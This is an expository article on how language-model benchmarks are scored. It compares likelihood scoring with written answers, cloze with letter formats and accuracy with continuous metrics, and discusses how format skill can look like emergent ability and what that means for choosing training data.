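In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a prompt that quotes a multiple-choice question, including the instruction to answer with a letter, and then asks how many of 100 readers would get it right: 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. In one case, Qwen3 4B gave "A" a probability of almost 1, although the prompt asked for a number, and the five numbers had a total probability of about $5 \times 10^{-12}$. A scorer can still produce a forecast by rescaling the five probabilities to add up to 1. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts ranked a correct reader above an incorrect one 49% of the time, where chance is 50%. Supplying the words "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised this to 62%.

 

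Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the probabilities of the options' first tokens, which they call the option mass, and treating a median below one half as a warning. With this prompt, the median was below one half for all nine models they tested, and the supplied opening raised it above one half for every model. But scores can still be useful when the option mass is low. In a test of whether models can tell their own correct trivia answers from wrong ones, "True" and "False" had almost no probability, yet comparing just those two words ranked the correct answer above the wrong one in 86% of pairs. Guo and colleagues therefore also advise reading what the model writes from the scored position and checking the scores against the outcome they should predict.

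Supplying the opening of the answer doesn't always help. Gemma 7B's accuracy on a test of moral decisions fell from 77.5% to 64.3% when the opening was supplied. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models pick numbers, Mistral 7B Instruct gave valid answers a total probability below 0.0001 even with a supplied opening. The opening also prevents the model from reasoning first, so the result can still differ from what a user would see.

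### When the written answer is the weaker measure

The case for scoring written answers applies mostly to instruction-tuned models. Wang and colleagues accept in their follow-up that ranking the options made sense for base models such as GPT-3, which follow instructions so poorly that nobody can interpret what they write. The probabilities these models assign may still favour the right option.

*Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the top-scoring candidate can differ from the answer the model would write. The researchers turned about 89,000 multiple-choice questions into sets of statements, one per option, and counted how often each of 95 models gave the true statement the lowest perplexity. They also had the models write an answer to the original question. Small models often did much better at ranking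 statements than at writing answers, while large models did better at writing answers. Instruction-tuned models started doing better at writing answers at a smaller size than base models did.

This comparison changes two things at once, since the models saw the list of options only when they had to write an answer. When Bondielli and colleagues kept the list and scored the options by likelihood, the results followed much the same pattern as the written answers. The small models therefore probably struggled mainly to choose from a list, and letter scoring doesn't remove that difficulty.

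Written answers can also fail for technical reasons. When Verma limited Qwen3 8B's replies to eight tokens on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored 0.08%, compared with 93.18% at a limit of 1,024 tokens. One of the cybersecurity tests that Berriche and colleagues audited stopped every reply at the first line break, when Qwen3.6 had only started its reasoning. Fixing this raised the model's score by 85.9 points.

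### The cost of reading and matching answers

*Survey Response Generation* (2025) found that generating free-text answers took orders of magnitude more GPU time than methods based on token probabilities, especially with reasoning models. The tester also has to find the answer in the text.

Pattern-matching rules take the least compute of any way to extract an answer from a model's written reply, but they can be badly wrong. Verma applied three rules to the same set of Qwen3 8B's replies to GSM8K. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is" gave 54.6%, because it sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the calculation. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) points out that rules written for English can also misread numbers in French or German, which use different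 decimal and thousands separators.

These errors don't affect all models equally. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026), 36 instruction-tuned models had to end their replies with "Final answer:" and their choice. On multiple-choice tests, pattern matching lowered Qwen3 32B's accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places, but hardly changed Gemma 3 27B's accuracy. Nearly all of Qwen's loss came from replies in which pattern matching found an answer but didn't match it correctly to the reference answer. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) reports the same problem with these two models on MMLU, where pattern matching put Gemma ahead and human graders put Qwen ahead.

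A trained model can read the replies more reliably. *xFinder* (2024) introduced one that extracts the answer or reports that there is no valid one. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a 210-million-parameter model to judge whether a reply matches the reference answer. On MMLU, it agreed with a large language model's labels 98.5% of the time, compared with 88.1% for pattern matching. Training took about 20 GPU hours, and judging a reply takes about 0.2 seconds on a laptop processor. The main expense was labelling about a million training examples with the large model, but other testers can reuse the result.

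The tester can also leave out the options altogether. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave models only the question, let them answer freely, and had a second model decide whether the reply meant the same as the reference answer. They measured how well this and other methods agreed with the true grade of each free answer, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B on hard mathematics problems:

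| Method | Agreement (π) |
|---|---|
| Matching by Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| Judging by DeepSeek V3 without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze format | 0.07 |

Chandak and colleagues suggest that the cloze result is so low partly because likelihood scoring leaves out the reasoning. Mathematics problems depend on reasoning far more than factual questions do, so the figure probably overstates the problem for tests of knowledge. On two harder exams, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Models also ranked differently under answer matching than under multiple choice.

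Across 17 models, matching cost no more than written multiple choice, even with DeepSeek V3 as the matcher. The models wrote longer replies when they saw the options, often solving the problem first and then checking each option, and the extra text cost more than running the matcher. Label scoring is still much cheaper than either method.

Matching also requires questions that make sense without their options and have only one correct answer. More than half of the questions in the two exams didn't meet this requirement, and those that remained were more often about science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a model's vague reply or several answers at once, so they suggest reporting multiple-choice scores as well.

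## Comparing models of different sizes

None of these problems has to spoil a comparison, as long as each costs every model the same number of points. That was the sixth premise, and it matters most when a tester compares a small model with a large one. Let $a_S$ and $a_L$ be the accuracies that the small and the large model would get on a perfect test, and $e_S$ and $e_L$ the errors that the scoring method adds. The measured lead of the large model is then:

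$$(a_L + e_L) - (a_S + e_S) = (a_L - a_S) + (e_L - e_S)$$

If the method lowers the small model's score by ten points and the large model's by two, the lead is eight points too big.

Nobody can measure these errors directly, since there is no perfect test. But a tester can score the same models in two ways. If the lead changes, at least one method has an error that differs between the models.

### GPT-3 at four sizes

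The 2021 results of Holtzman and colleagues allow this check for four sizes of GPT-3. These are accuracies without demonstrations, in percent:

| Test | Scoring rule | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B | Gain from 2.7B to 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Raw score | 53.7 | 54.5 | 69.0 | 63.6 | 9.9 |
| | PMI | 72.3 | 80.0 | 81.0 | 71.4 | −0.9 |
| HellaSwag | Raw score | 34.5 | 40.8 | 48.8 | 57.6 | 23.1 |
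| | Per-token average | 41.4 | 53.5 | 66.2 | 77.2 | 35.8 |
| OpenBookQA | Raw score | 17.2 | 22.4 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 16.0 |
| | PMI | 42.8 | 48.0 | 50.4 | 58.0 | 15.2 |

On SST-2, the 13B model scores higher than the 175B model under the raw score, and under PMI even the 2.7B model does. Some of this reversal is due to using a single prompt. When Holtzman and colleagues averaged over 15 templates, larger GPT-3 models did better under both rules. From the smallest to the largest model, accuracy rose by 16.4 points with the raw score (56.1% to 72.5%) but by only 8.6 with PMI (66.2% to 74.8%). PMI raised the smallest model's accuracy by 10.1 points and the largest model's by 2.3, so about half of the raw score's gain from size came from a handicap that PMI removes.

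On HellaSwag, the models rank in the same order under both scoring rules, but the per-token average adds 6.9 points to the smallest model's score and 19.6 to the largest's. A curve fitted to these scores to predict a bigger model's performance would be much steeper with the average. On OpenBookQA, PMI adds about 25 points to the scores of both the smallest and largest models, so the absolute scores are hard to interpret, but the gain from size is almost the same with or without PMI.

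Even with demonstrations, the ranking of models can depend on the scoring method. With four demonstrations on SST-2, the 6.7B model was the best of the four models with the raw score (92.9%) and the worst with PMI (79.8%).

*Small Language Models are Good Too* (Lepagnol, Gerald and colleagues, 2024) compared 72 models with 77 million to 40 billion parameters on 15 classification datasets, using verbalizers and no demonstrations. Model size and score were not significantly correlated on ten of the datasets. The correlation was clearly positive on one and clearly negative on two, including IMDb film reviews (−0.29).

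I would be wrong to read this as proof that size is irrelevant, because the 72 models differ in much more than size.

Lepagnol and colleagues left out the mT0 family's scores on four datasets because mT0 had been trained on those datasets, and other instruction-tuned models in the comparison may have had a similar advantage. The study also found no significant effect of the scoring rule on average, but large effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero. In the four-demonstration test on SST-2, for example, PMI lowered the 6.7B model's accuracy by 13.1 points and raised the 175B model's by 5.6.

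### One benchmark, seven sets of scores

The choice between letters and answer texts affects comparisons even more than the scoring rule. *OLMES*, the testing standard from the Allen Institute for AI, grew out of this problem. Its starting point is a collection of published ARC-Challenge scores from Hugging Face's leaderboard and from the developers of Llama 2, Mistral, Falcon, OLMo and Llama 3. The last row has the scores under OLMES itself:

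| Where the score appeared | Format | Demonstrations | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | cloze | 25 | 53.1 | 59.4 | 60.2 | 60.0 |
| Llama 2 paper | cloze | 0 | 45.9 | 49.4 | | |
| Mistral paper | probably cloze | 0 | 43.2 | 48.8 | | 55.5 |
| Falcon paper | cloze | 0 | 45.9 | 49.4 | | 54.9 |
| OLMo paper | cloze | 0 | 48.5 | | | |
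| Llama 3 model card | letter | 25 | 53.7 | 67.6 | 78.6 | |
| OLMES | better of the two | 5 | 54.2 | 67.3 | 79.3 | 78.6 |

Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B score 59.4% and 60.2% on the leaderboard but are 11 points apart on Meta's model card, although the test has the same name in both, "25-shot ARC-Challenge". Combining Llama 3 8B's score from the model card with Mistral 7B's from the leaderboard gives Llama 3 8B a lead of 18.6 points, compared with 0.7 under OLMES.

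OLMES also fixes the remaining choices, giving every benchmark a set prompt and five hand-picked demonstrations whose correct answers are spread over the answer letters. Small changes to the wording or the demonstrations matter little. Averaging over four versions of the prompt changed the scores of five models on three benchmarks by at most 1.4 points.

### Where the letter format overtakes the cloze format

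Under these fixed conditions, OLMES compares the two formats on 15 base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, letter | ARC-Challenge, cloze | MMLU, letter | MMLU, cloze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 24.1 | 31.4 | 26.5 | 31.1 |
| OLMo 7B | 27.2 | 46.4 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
| Falcon 7B | 27.2 | 49.7 | 28.0 | 42.1 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B | 50.6 | 47.3 | 40.4 | 37.1 |
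| Llama 2 7B | 52.6 | 54.2 | 46.2 | 44.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 67.3 | 56.2 | 55.8 | 47.6 |
| OLMo 7B 0424 | 66.9 | 51.2 | 54.4 | 42.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.3 | 57.1 | 66.6 | 51.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.7 | 69.0 | 79.8 | 60.7 |

Eight of the nine weakest models score between 24% and 28% on ARC-Challenge when they answer by letter, about what guessing would get. The cloze format separates the same eight more clearly, with scores from 31% to 50%. For the strongest models, the cloze format is less informative than the letter format. Llama 3 70B gets 6.3% of the questions wrong by letter and 31% wrong in the cloze format, and many of the extra errors must come from the format.

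StableLM 2, with only 1.6 billion parameters, is the exception among the weak models. It beats Falcon 7B by 23.4 points when answering by letter but loses to it by 2.4 points in the cloze format. Size therefore doesn't determine when a model learns to use letters. In OLMES' extended results, even Qwen2 0.5B scores higher on ARC-Challenge by letter (48.4%) than in the cloze format.

The same crossover happens within a single training run. OLMES tracks the MMLU accuracy of OLMo 7B 0424, an updated version of OLMo 7B, during training. At first, the model's cloze accuracy rises while its letter accuracy stays at chance. After about 400 billion tokens, letter accuracy starts to climb and soon passes cloze accuracy, which levels off.

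Later work also found that models learn to complete factual sentences before they can answer multiple-choice questions. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became competent at sentence completion at 70,000 training steps, open questions at 85,000 and multiple choice at 99,000. Multiple-choice questions with a negation took until step 868,000. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC*, a competition on how to test models early in training, used a cloze version of MMLU as its baseline. This version produced usable learning curves, while the letter format didn't.

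On some benchmarks, the crossover from cloze to letter answers comes much later. On HellaSwag, Llama 3 70B still scored slightly higher in the cloze format (89.5%) than by letter (89.1%). The newer Qwen2.5 72B scored higher by letter, at 97.5%.

### A correction that suits weak models

OLMES also prescribes how to correct the cloze scores on each benchmark:

| Correction | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| PMI | ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA |
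| Per-character average | ARC-Easy, HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA, MMLU |
| None (raw score) | BoolQ, WinoGrande |

PMI is for benchmarks whose answers tend to be unusual phrases. The per-character average was the best or nearly the best rule on its five benchmarks, and it needs no extra runs. On BoolQ, this average would favour "yes" over "no" only because "yes" has one more letter. On WinoGrande, the scored text is the same for both options and only the prompt differs, so no correction changes the result.

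Choosing the best correction for each model separately would have raised scores by an average of 1.1 points on BoolQ and at most 0.6 on the other benchmarks. On MMLU, the better correction varied with model strength. PMI was better for the five weakest models and the per-character average for the five strongest, though never by more than 1.5 points.

On CommonsenseQA, the choice of correction reverses the ranking of Falcon 7B and Llama 3 8B. Falcon leads by 3.5 points with PMI (73.4% against 69.9%) but trails by 3.9 with the per-character average (70.3% against 74.2%). Applying the same correction to every model can therefore still favour the weaker ones.

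### How format skill can look like a sudden gain in knowledge

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) drew attention to tasks on which small models do no better than guessing and larger ones suddenly do well. On MMLU, one of its examples, the 7-billion-parameter versions of DeepMind's Chinchilla and Gopher scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing, in all four subject groups. The largest versions, Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters and Gopher with 280 billion, scored far higher.

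A jump like this doesn't require a jump in knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and can find the right letter for a share $b$ of the answers it knows. It guesses on everything else. With four options, its letter accuracy is:

$$kb + \frac{1 - kb}{4}$$

In this invented training run, knowledge grows by the same amount between checkpoints, but the model learns to use letters mostly between the third and the fourth:

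| Checkpoint | Knows the answer ($k$) | Finds the letter ($b$) | Letter accuracy | Accuracy with perfect use of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| 2 | 25% | 0% | 25.0% | 43.8% |
| 3 | 30% | 10% | 27.3% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 35% | 80% | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | 40% | 100% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

Letter accuracy jumps by almost 19 points between two checkpoints, although the model has learned only 5% more of the answers.

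The two versions of OLMo 7B differ much more in their letter scores than in their cloze scores. The developers announced the newer one as a 24-point improvement on MMLU. Under OLMES, its MMLU score is 26.1 points higher in letter format but only 1.9 points higher in cloze format. On CommonsenseQA, letter accuracy rose from 20.8% to 85.8%, above Llama 3 70B's 83.2%, while cloze accuracy slipped from 70.8% to 70.4%. The newer version was trained partly on instruction data, which probably taught it how to answer questions with a letter.

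*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) offers a rival explanation, based on task difficulty. It finds that MMLU accuracy stays at chance until a model's pretraining loss, its average error at predicting text, falls below a threshold, and it hypothesizes that harder tasks have such thresholds. But MMLU's questions require the same facts in cloze and letter formats, and cloze accuracy rises long before letter accuracy does. Difficulty can therefore explain the threshold only if it includes the difficulty of using the letters. The hypothesis is more plausible for GSM8K, whose math problems have no answer options.

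Whether a small model learns the answer format can also depend on the random seed. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes continued training of Qwen2.5 models on data with 10% MMLU examples, using 80 seeds. Some of the 0.5B models stayed near 0% because they failed to follow the format, while the others scored 25% or more. Larger models learned the task reliably from the same data. The measured gap between one small model and one large one can therefore be big or small depending on the small model's seed.

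### Training on the test task

*Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) provides the most direct test of how much format skill matters. It defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test when deciding how to train a model, such as adding question-and-answer data or choosing the data mix that does best on benchmarks. This isn't cheating, unlike training on the test questions themselves, but some developers do much more of it than others.

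They took 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. They then fitted this equation:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the compute used in pretraining, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing. Accuracy rises with compute at the rate $\alpha$, but only above the threshold $c_e$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the accuracy advantage of newer models at equal compute. The last term is noise.

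Newer models led older ones by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same task data. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the lead to 0.5 points on both tests, which was no longer significant. Most of the improvement was in the older models, which had often started at chance.

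Fine-tuning could have closed the gap by teaching the older models facts instead of the format. Another of their experiments makes this unlikely, because it changes only the format and trains nothing. These are the leads of newer models, in points:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Letter | Letter, after fine-tuning all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
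| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 | 0.5 |

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models do better on MMLU largely because they are better at multiple choice, not because they know more for the same amount of compute. One objection is that the cloze format might hide a real lead because it compresses differences between strong models. In OLMES, MMLU scores range from 25% to 80% when models answer by letter and from 31% to 61% in the cloze format. At that ratio, a true lead of 6.8 points should appear as nearly 4 points in the cloze format, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found 0.8.

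The effect is strong enough to change conclusions about whole families of models. When models were scored by answer letter, every Pythia model performed at chance on MMLU, whatever its size, and Qwen 1.5 looked far better than Llama 2. After the same fine-tuning, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

Fine-tuning also made the sudden gain appear at a smaller scale. Among the older models, MMLU accuracy began to rise at about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, it began to rise at about $5.6 \times 10^{20}$, the scale of Pythia 410M. A linear fit on the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) uses fine-tuned checkpoints of smaller models to predict when larger ones will start to do well without fine-tuning.

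GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so the result on that test shows that format skill involves more than answer letters. Without a cloze result for GSM8K, we cannot rule out that fine-tuning taught the older models some mathematics.

### Taking each model's better result

OLMES handles the crossover by keeping the higher of each model's two scores on every benchmark, since either format alone understates some models' ability. Pythia 1B and Falcon 7B score equally poorly on science questions when only letter answers are used, and Llama 3 8B scores barely higher than Llama 2 13B when only the cloze format is used. The rule also gives some protection against letter preferences, because a model that answers "B" to everything will get its cloze score instead.

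The obvious objection is that the models then sit different tests. Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*, call this a format confounder. Lee and colleagues complain that picking the better format for each benchmark only reports the difference without explaining it. The table shows what the rule does to three comparisons on MMLU, as the lead of the first model over the second:

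| Comparison | Cloze | Letter | Better format |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B 0424 and OLMo 7B | 1.9 | 26.1 | 13.9 |
| StableLM 2 1.6B and OLMo 7B | −3.4 | 12.1 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 70B and Llama 3 8B | 9.6 | 13.2 | 13.2 |

Both Llama models score higher by letter, so the rule compares them in the same format. In the other two rows, it subtracts one model's cloze score from another's letter score, so the 13.9-point difference between the OLMo versions doesn't measure how much more the new one knows or how much better it handles multiple choice. StableLM 2 and OLMo 7B appear tied, although each is clearly ahead in one format.

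The rule is still better than using letters for every model, which would make half of the models in OLMES indistinguishable. It works well for a leaderboard that needs one number per model. A tester who claims that one model has more knowledge than another should report both scores, which takes no extra testing because the rule already requires both. A lead in both formats is good evidence for the claim. If a model leads only when answering by letter, the more likely explanation is that it handles the format better, especially if the other model scores near chance.

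Bunn and colleagues also object that the rule doubles the number of evaluations. The added computing depends on which format the tester already uses. Adding the letter format to a cloze test takes little extra computing, but adding the cloze format to a letter test with four options multiplies the number of runs by five.

### Teaching every model the format first

Bunn and colleagues (GEM evaluation workshop, 2025) propose briefly fine-tuning each checkpoint on other multiple-choice questions, then scoring the answer letters on the real test. The fine-tuning is meant to remove differences in how well checkpoints handle the multiple-choice format. The method is for checkpoints that give the right answer text the highest probability but pick the wrong letter. It resembles that of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, but uses less training and is applied to a single model during its development.

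They tried it on ten checkpoints of OLMo 1B, with 32,000 training examples for each. Half came from SciQ and half from SWAG, a test about everyday situations. On ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, only the fine-tuned models' accuracy rose steadily over the ten checkpoints. The other methods gave flat or noisy curves. These are the results for the final checkpoint:

| Test | Letter | Letter, three demonstrations | Cloze | Letter after fine-tuning |
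|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 24.7 | 24.4 | 46.1 | 57.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20.9 | 21.8 | 33.9 | 49.0 |
| HellaSwag | 24.6 | 23.8 | 39.8 | 51.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 27.5 | 28.8 | 22.5 | 37.6 |
| SocialIQA | 33.6 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| PIQA | 51.6 | 46.9 | 73.4 | 62.4 |

Fine-tuning beat the cloze format on every test here except PIQA. Adding three demonstrations to the prompt didn't improve the results, so showing this model the format that way wasn't enough.

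The cloze scores are a weak baseline, however, because Bunn and colleagues used the raw score without demonstrations. OLMES, which uses five demonstrations and its own corrections, reports cloze scores for OLMo 1B of 68.3% on ARC-Easy, 62.2% on CommonsenseQA, 65.2% on HellaSwag and 47.6% on OpenBookQA. These are about 10 to 14 points above the fine-tuned letter scores. That version of the model may have had more training, but the gap is large enough to doubt that fine-tuning gets more out of a small model than a careful cloze test does.

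Accuracy also depends on the training questions. The final checkpoint scored 58.3% on ARC-Easy after fine-tuning on SciQ alone, but only 35.3% after fine-tuning on SWAG alone. Both datasets train the model to answer with one of four letters, so the difference suggests that the model also learned something about science questions from SciQ, or that the format it learned from SWAG didn't transfer. When an artificial test of colour questions had ten options instead of four, the accuracy of the model fine-tuned on the mixture fell from 100% to 85%.

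Erkan, writing for the AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a lighter method that doesn't change the model's weights. It trains ten small vectors for about 80 steps on the benchmark's own training questions, which takes a minute and a half. For a 7B model, the vectors contain about 0.0006% as many numbers as the model has parameters. So few numbers can't store many facts, which makes it more plausible that the method teaches only the format. But they could still encode which answers are common in that benchmark, and the method doesn't work for tests like MMLU that have no training questions of their own.

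Both methods use labelled examples, so the results are no longer zero-shot. The results measure what a model could do after some preparation, which is useful to a developer who plans to fine-tune it. Someone who wants to use a base model as it is needs the scores from before fine-tuning.

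## Accuracy or the probability of the correct answer

Fine-tuning and better formats change how a model answers, but the score is still accuracy, the share of questions it gets right. A tester can also score a model by the probability it assigns to the correct answer, whether or not another option is more probable. This matters most to developers who test small models to make decisions about large ones.

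### Small models as stand-ins for large ones

Developers often choose training data by comparing small proxy models, because training a large model on every candidate dataset would cost too much. This works if small and large models rank the datasets in the same order. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines decision accuracy as the share of dataset pairs that small and large models rank in the same order. Choosing at random would give 50%.

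Accuracy makes such decisions harder because it hides progress. If the probability of the correct answer rises, accuracy doesn't change until that answer overtakes all the other options. Three other scores avoid this all-or-nothing step. For a prompt $x$ with the correct answer $y^*$:

$$\text{answer probability} = P(y^* \mid x) \qquad\qquad \text{relative probability} = \frac{P(y^* \mid x)}{\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)}$$

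$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(y^* \mid x)}{|y^*|_{\text{bytes}}}$$

The sum is over the listed options. Bits per byte is the only one of the three scores for which lower is better. The tester averages each score over all questions.

Here is an invented training run for the question about the Earth's outer core, with three options in the cloze format:

| Checkpoint | " liquid iron alloy" | " rock" | " water" | Accuracy | Relative probability | Bits per byte |
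|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.009 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.060 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

From the first checkpoint to the third, the correct answer becomes 40 times as probable, but accuracy stays at 0. From the third to the fourth, it becomes only 1.5 times as probable, and accuracy jumps to 1. On a benchmark with thousands of questions, different questions make this jump at different times, so average accuracy rises more smoothly. But early in training, few correct answers are close to becoming the most probable option, so most of the progress doesn't show up in accuracy.

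Long answers have tiny probabilities, so a few questions with short answers can dominate an average of plain answer probabilities. Many testers therefore use the geometric mean probability per character, $P(y^* \mid x)^{1/|y^*|_{\text{char}}}$. If every character takes one byte, this equals $2^{-b}$, where $b$ is the answer's bits per byte. The two scores then contain the same information about any single question and differ only in how they average over questions.

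### Are sudden gains a product of the metric?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* describes emergent abilities as sudden gains that appear only in larger models and that nobody can predict by extrapolating from smaller ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the jumps come from the researcher's choice of metric, and that the same model outputs can show steady progress under a different one.

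Addition is their best-known example. According to Quanta Magazine, they chose metrics that showed larger models getting more and more of the digits right. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit sum right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then gets the whole sum right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct sums goes from 3% to 17% to 59%. Accuracy per digit rises in equal steps, but accuracy on whole sums starts near zero and then climbs steeply.

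One objection to the claim that all emergence comes from the metric is that some tasks have real thresholds. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. This is a good counterexample, but it doesn't show that the jumps on benchmarks such as MMLU come from a lack of layers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous metrics smooth out only some jumps. In some of the remaining cases, training runs with different random seeds fall into two groups, one with the ability and one without.

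Another objection is that users often need the whole answer to be right. A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong, so someone using the model for bookkeeping cares about the 59% figure for whole answers. Progress on single digits helps predict when the model will become reliable, but it doesn't make the model reliable any sooner.

Continuous metrics can't reveal knowledge that the answer format hides. If a model can't match letters to options on a four-option question, the relative probability of the correct letter can stay near 0.25, as accuracy does, so the tester has to change the format as well as the metric.

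### What gets lost on the way to accuracy

If the choice of metric were the whole problem, any continuous score should be easy to predict from a model's size and training. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that this isn't so. They scored five families of base models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using the LM Evaluation Harness, and followed each question through the steps that lead to accuracy:

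$$\log P(y^* \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; P(y^* \mid x) \;\rightarrow\; \frac{P(y^* \mid x)}{\sum_y P(y \mid x)} \;\rightarrow\; \text{accuracy}$$

At each step, they calculated the rank correlation between each question's score and the compute used in pretraining. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always went with a higher score. On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by log-probability. Exponentiating doesn't change the order of the scores, so the figure was the same for answer probability. Dividing that probability by the total for the listed options reduced the figure to about 40%, and converting the result to accuracy reduced it further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

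The second step reduces predictability so much because it introduces the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.4 on a question with four options. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model gets the question right. If one of them has the remaining 0.6, the model gets it wrong. To predict accuracy, a developer must therefore also predict how the probabilities of particular wrong answers will change.

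The Brier score has the same problem. It sums the squared differences between the options' relative probabilities and their ideal values, which are 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. It is continuous, but it tracked compute no better than relative probability did, because it also depends on the wrong options. This limits the earlier argument about metrics, since a continuous score can remove a sudden jump and still be hard to predict.

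Part of the final drop, from relative probability to accuracy, is built into the measurement. Take an ideal question that all models below a certain amount of compute get wrong and all models above it get right. If a share $q$ of the models get it right, the rank correlation is approximately:

$$\sqrt{3q(1-q)}$$

This is at most 0.87, and it falls below 0.75 if fewer than a quarter or more than three quarters of the models answer correctly. So even a perfectly regular question can miss the threshold when scored by accuracy. Relative probability doesn't have this limit, so the drop from 90% to 40% is the stronger evidence.

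Averaging over many questions doesn't fully solve the problem. When probability moves from one wrong option to another, accuracy changes only if one of them was competing with the correct answer for the highest probability, so these shifts don't simply cancel out across questions. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that the probabilities of correct and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases, but that the probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude for the same probability of the correct answer. It's therefore unclear whether such predictions would be accurate enough.

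Developers mostly need a benchmark's average score, which is easier to predict than single questions. A common method has two steps. It first predicts the loss $L$ on the correct answers, meaning their average negative log-probability, from the compute $C$, and then converts the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E \qquad\qquad \text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

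The other letters are constants that the developer fits to the results of small models. Magnusson and colleagues used this method to predict the accuracy of models with one billion parameters, with an average error of 3.1 points. That error is small enough for a decent forecast of a single model's score, but too large for choosing between two datasets whose models score one point apart.

### Which score picks the better training data

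*DataDecide* tests such choices directly. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets, including well-known web collections and versions of them with different filters or mixtures. The models came in 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds each. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they counted as better the one whose billion-parameter models had the higher accuracy on the ten OLMES benchmarks in the cloze format, averaged over the three seeds.

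Ranking the datasets by the accuracy of models with 150 million parameters identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs. None of eight methods for extrapolating from several model sizes did better with the same compute. Some mistakes are unavoidable because, even at one billion parameters, accuracy could have a standard deviation of up to 2 points between seeds.

Replacing the small models' accuracy with answer probability helped on five of the ten benchmarks and made little difference on the rest, at least at small sizes. Decisions based on continuous scores were more than 80% correct on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag using 0.01% of the large model's compute, which is roughly what it takes to train the model with 10 million parameters. The same was true of HumanEval and MBPP, two programming benchmarks on which small models' accuracy had been nearly useless.

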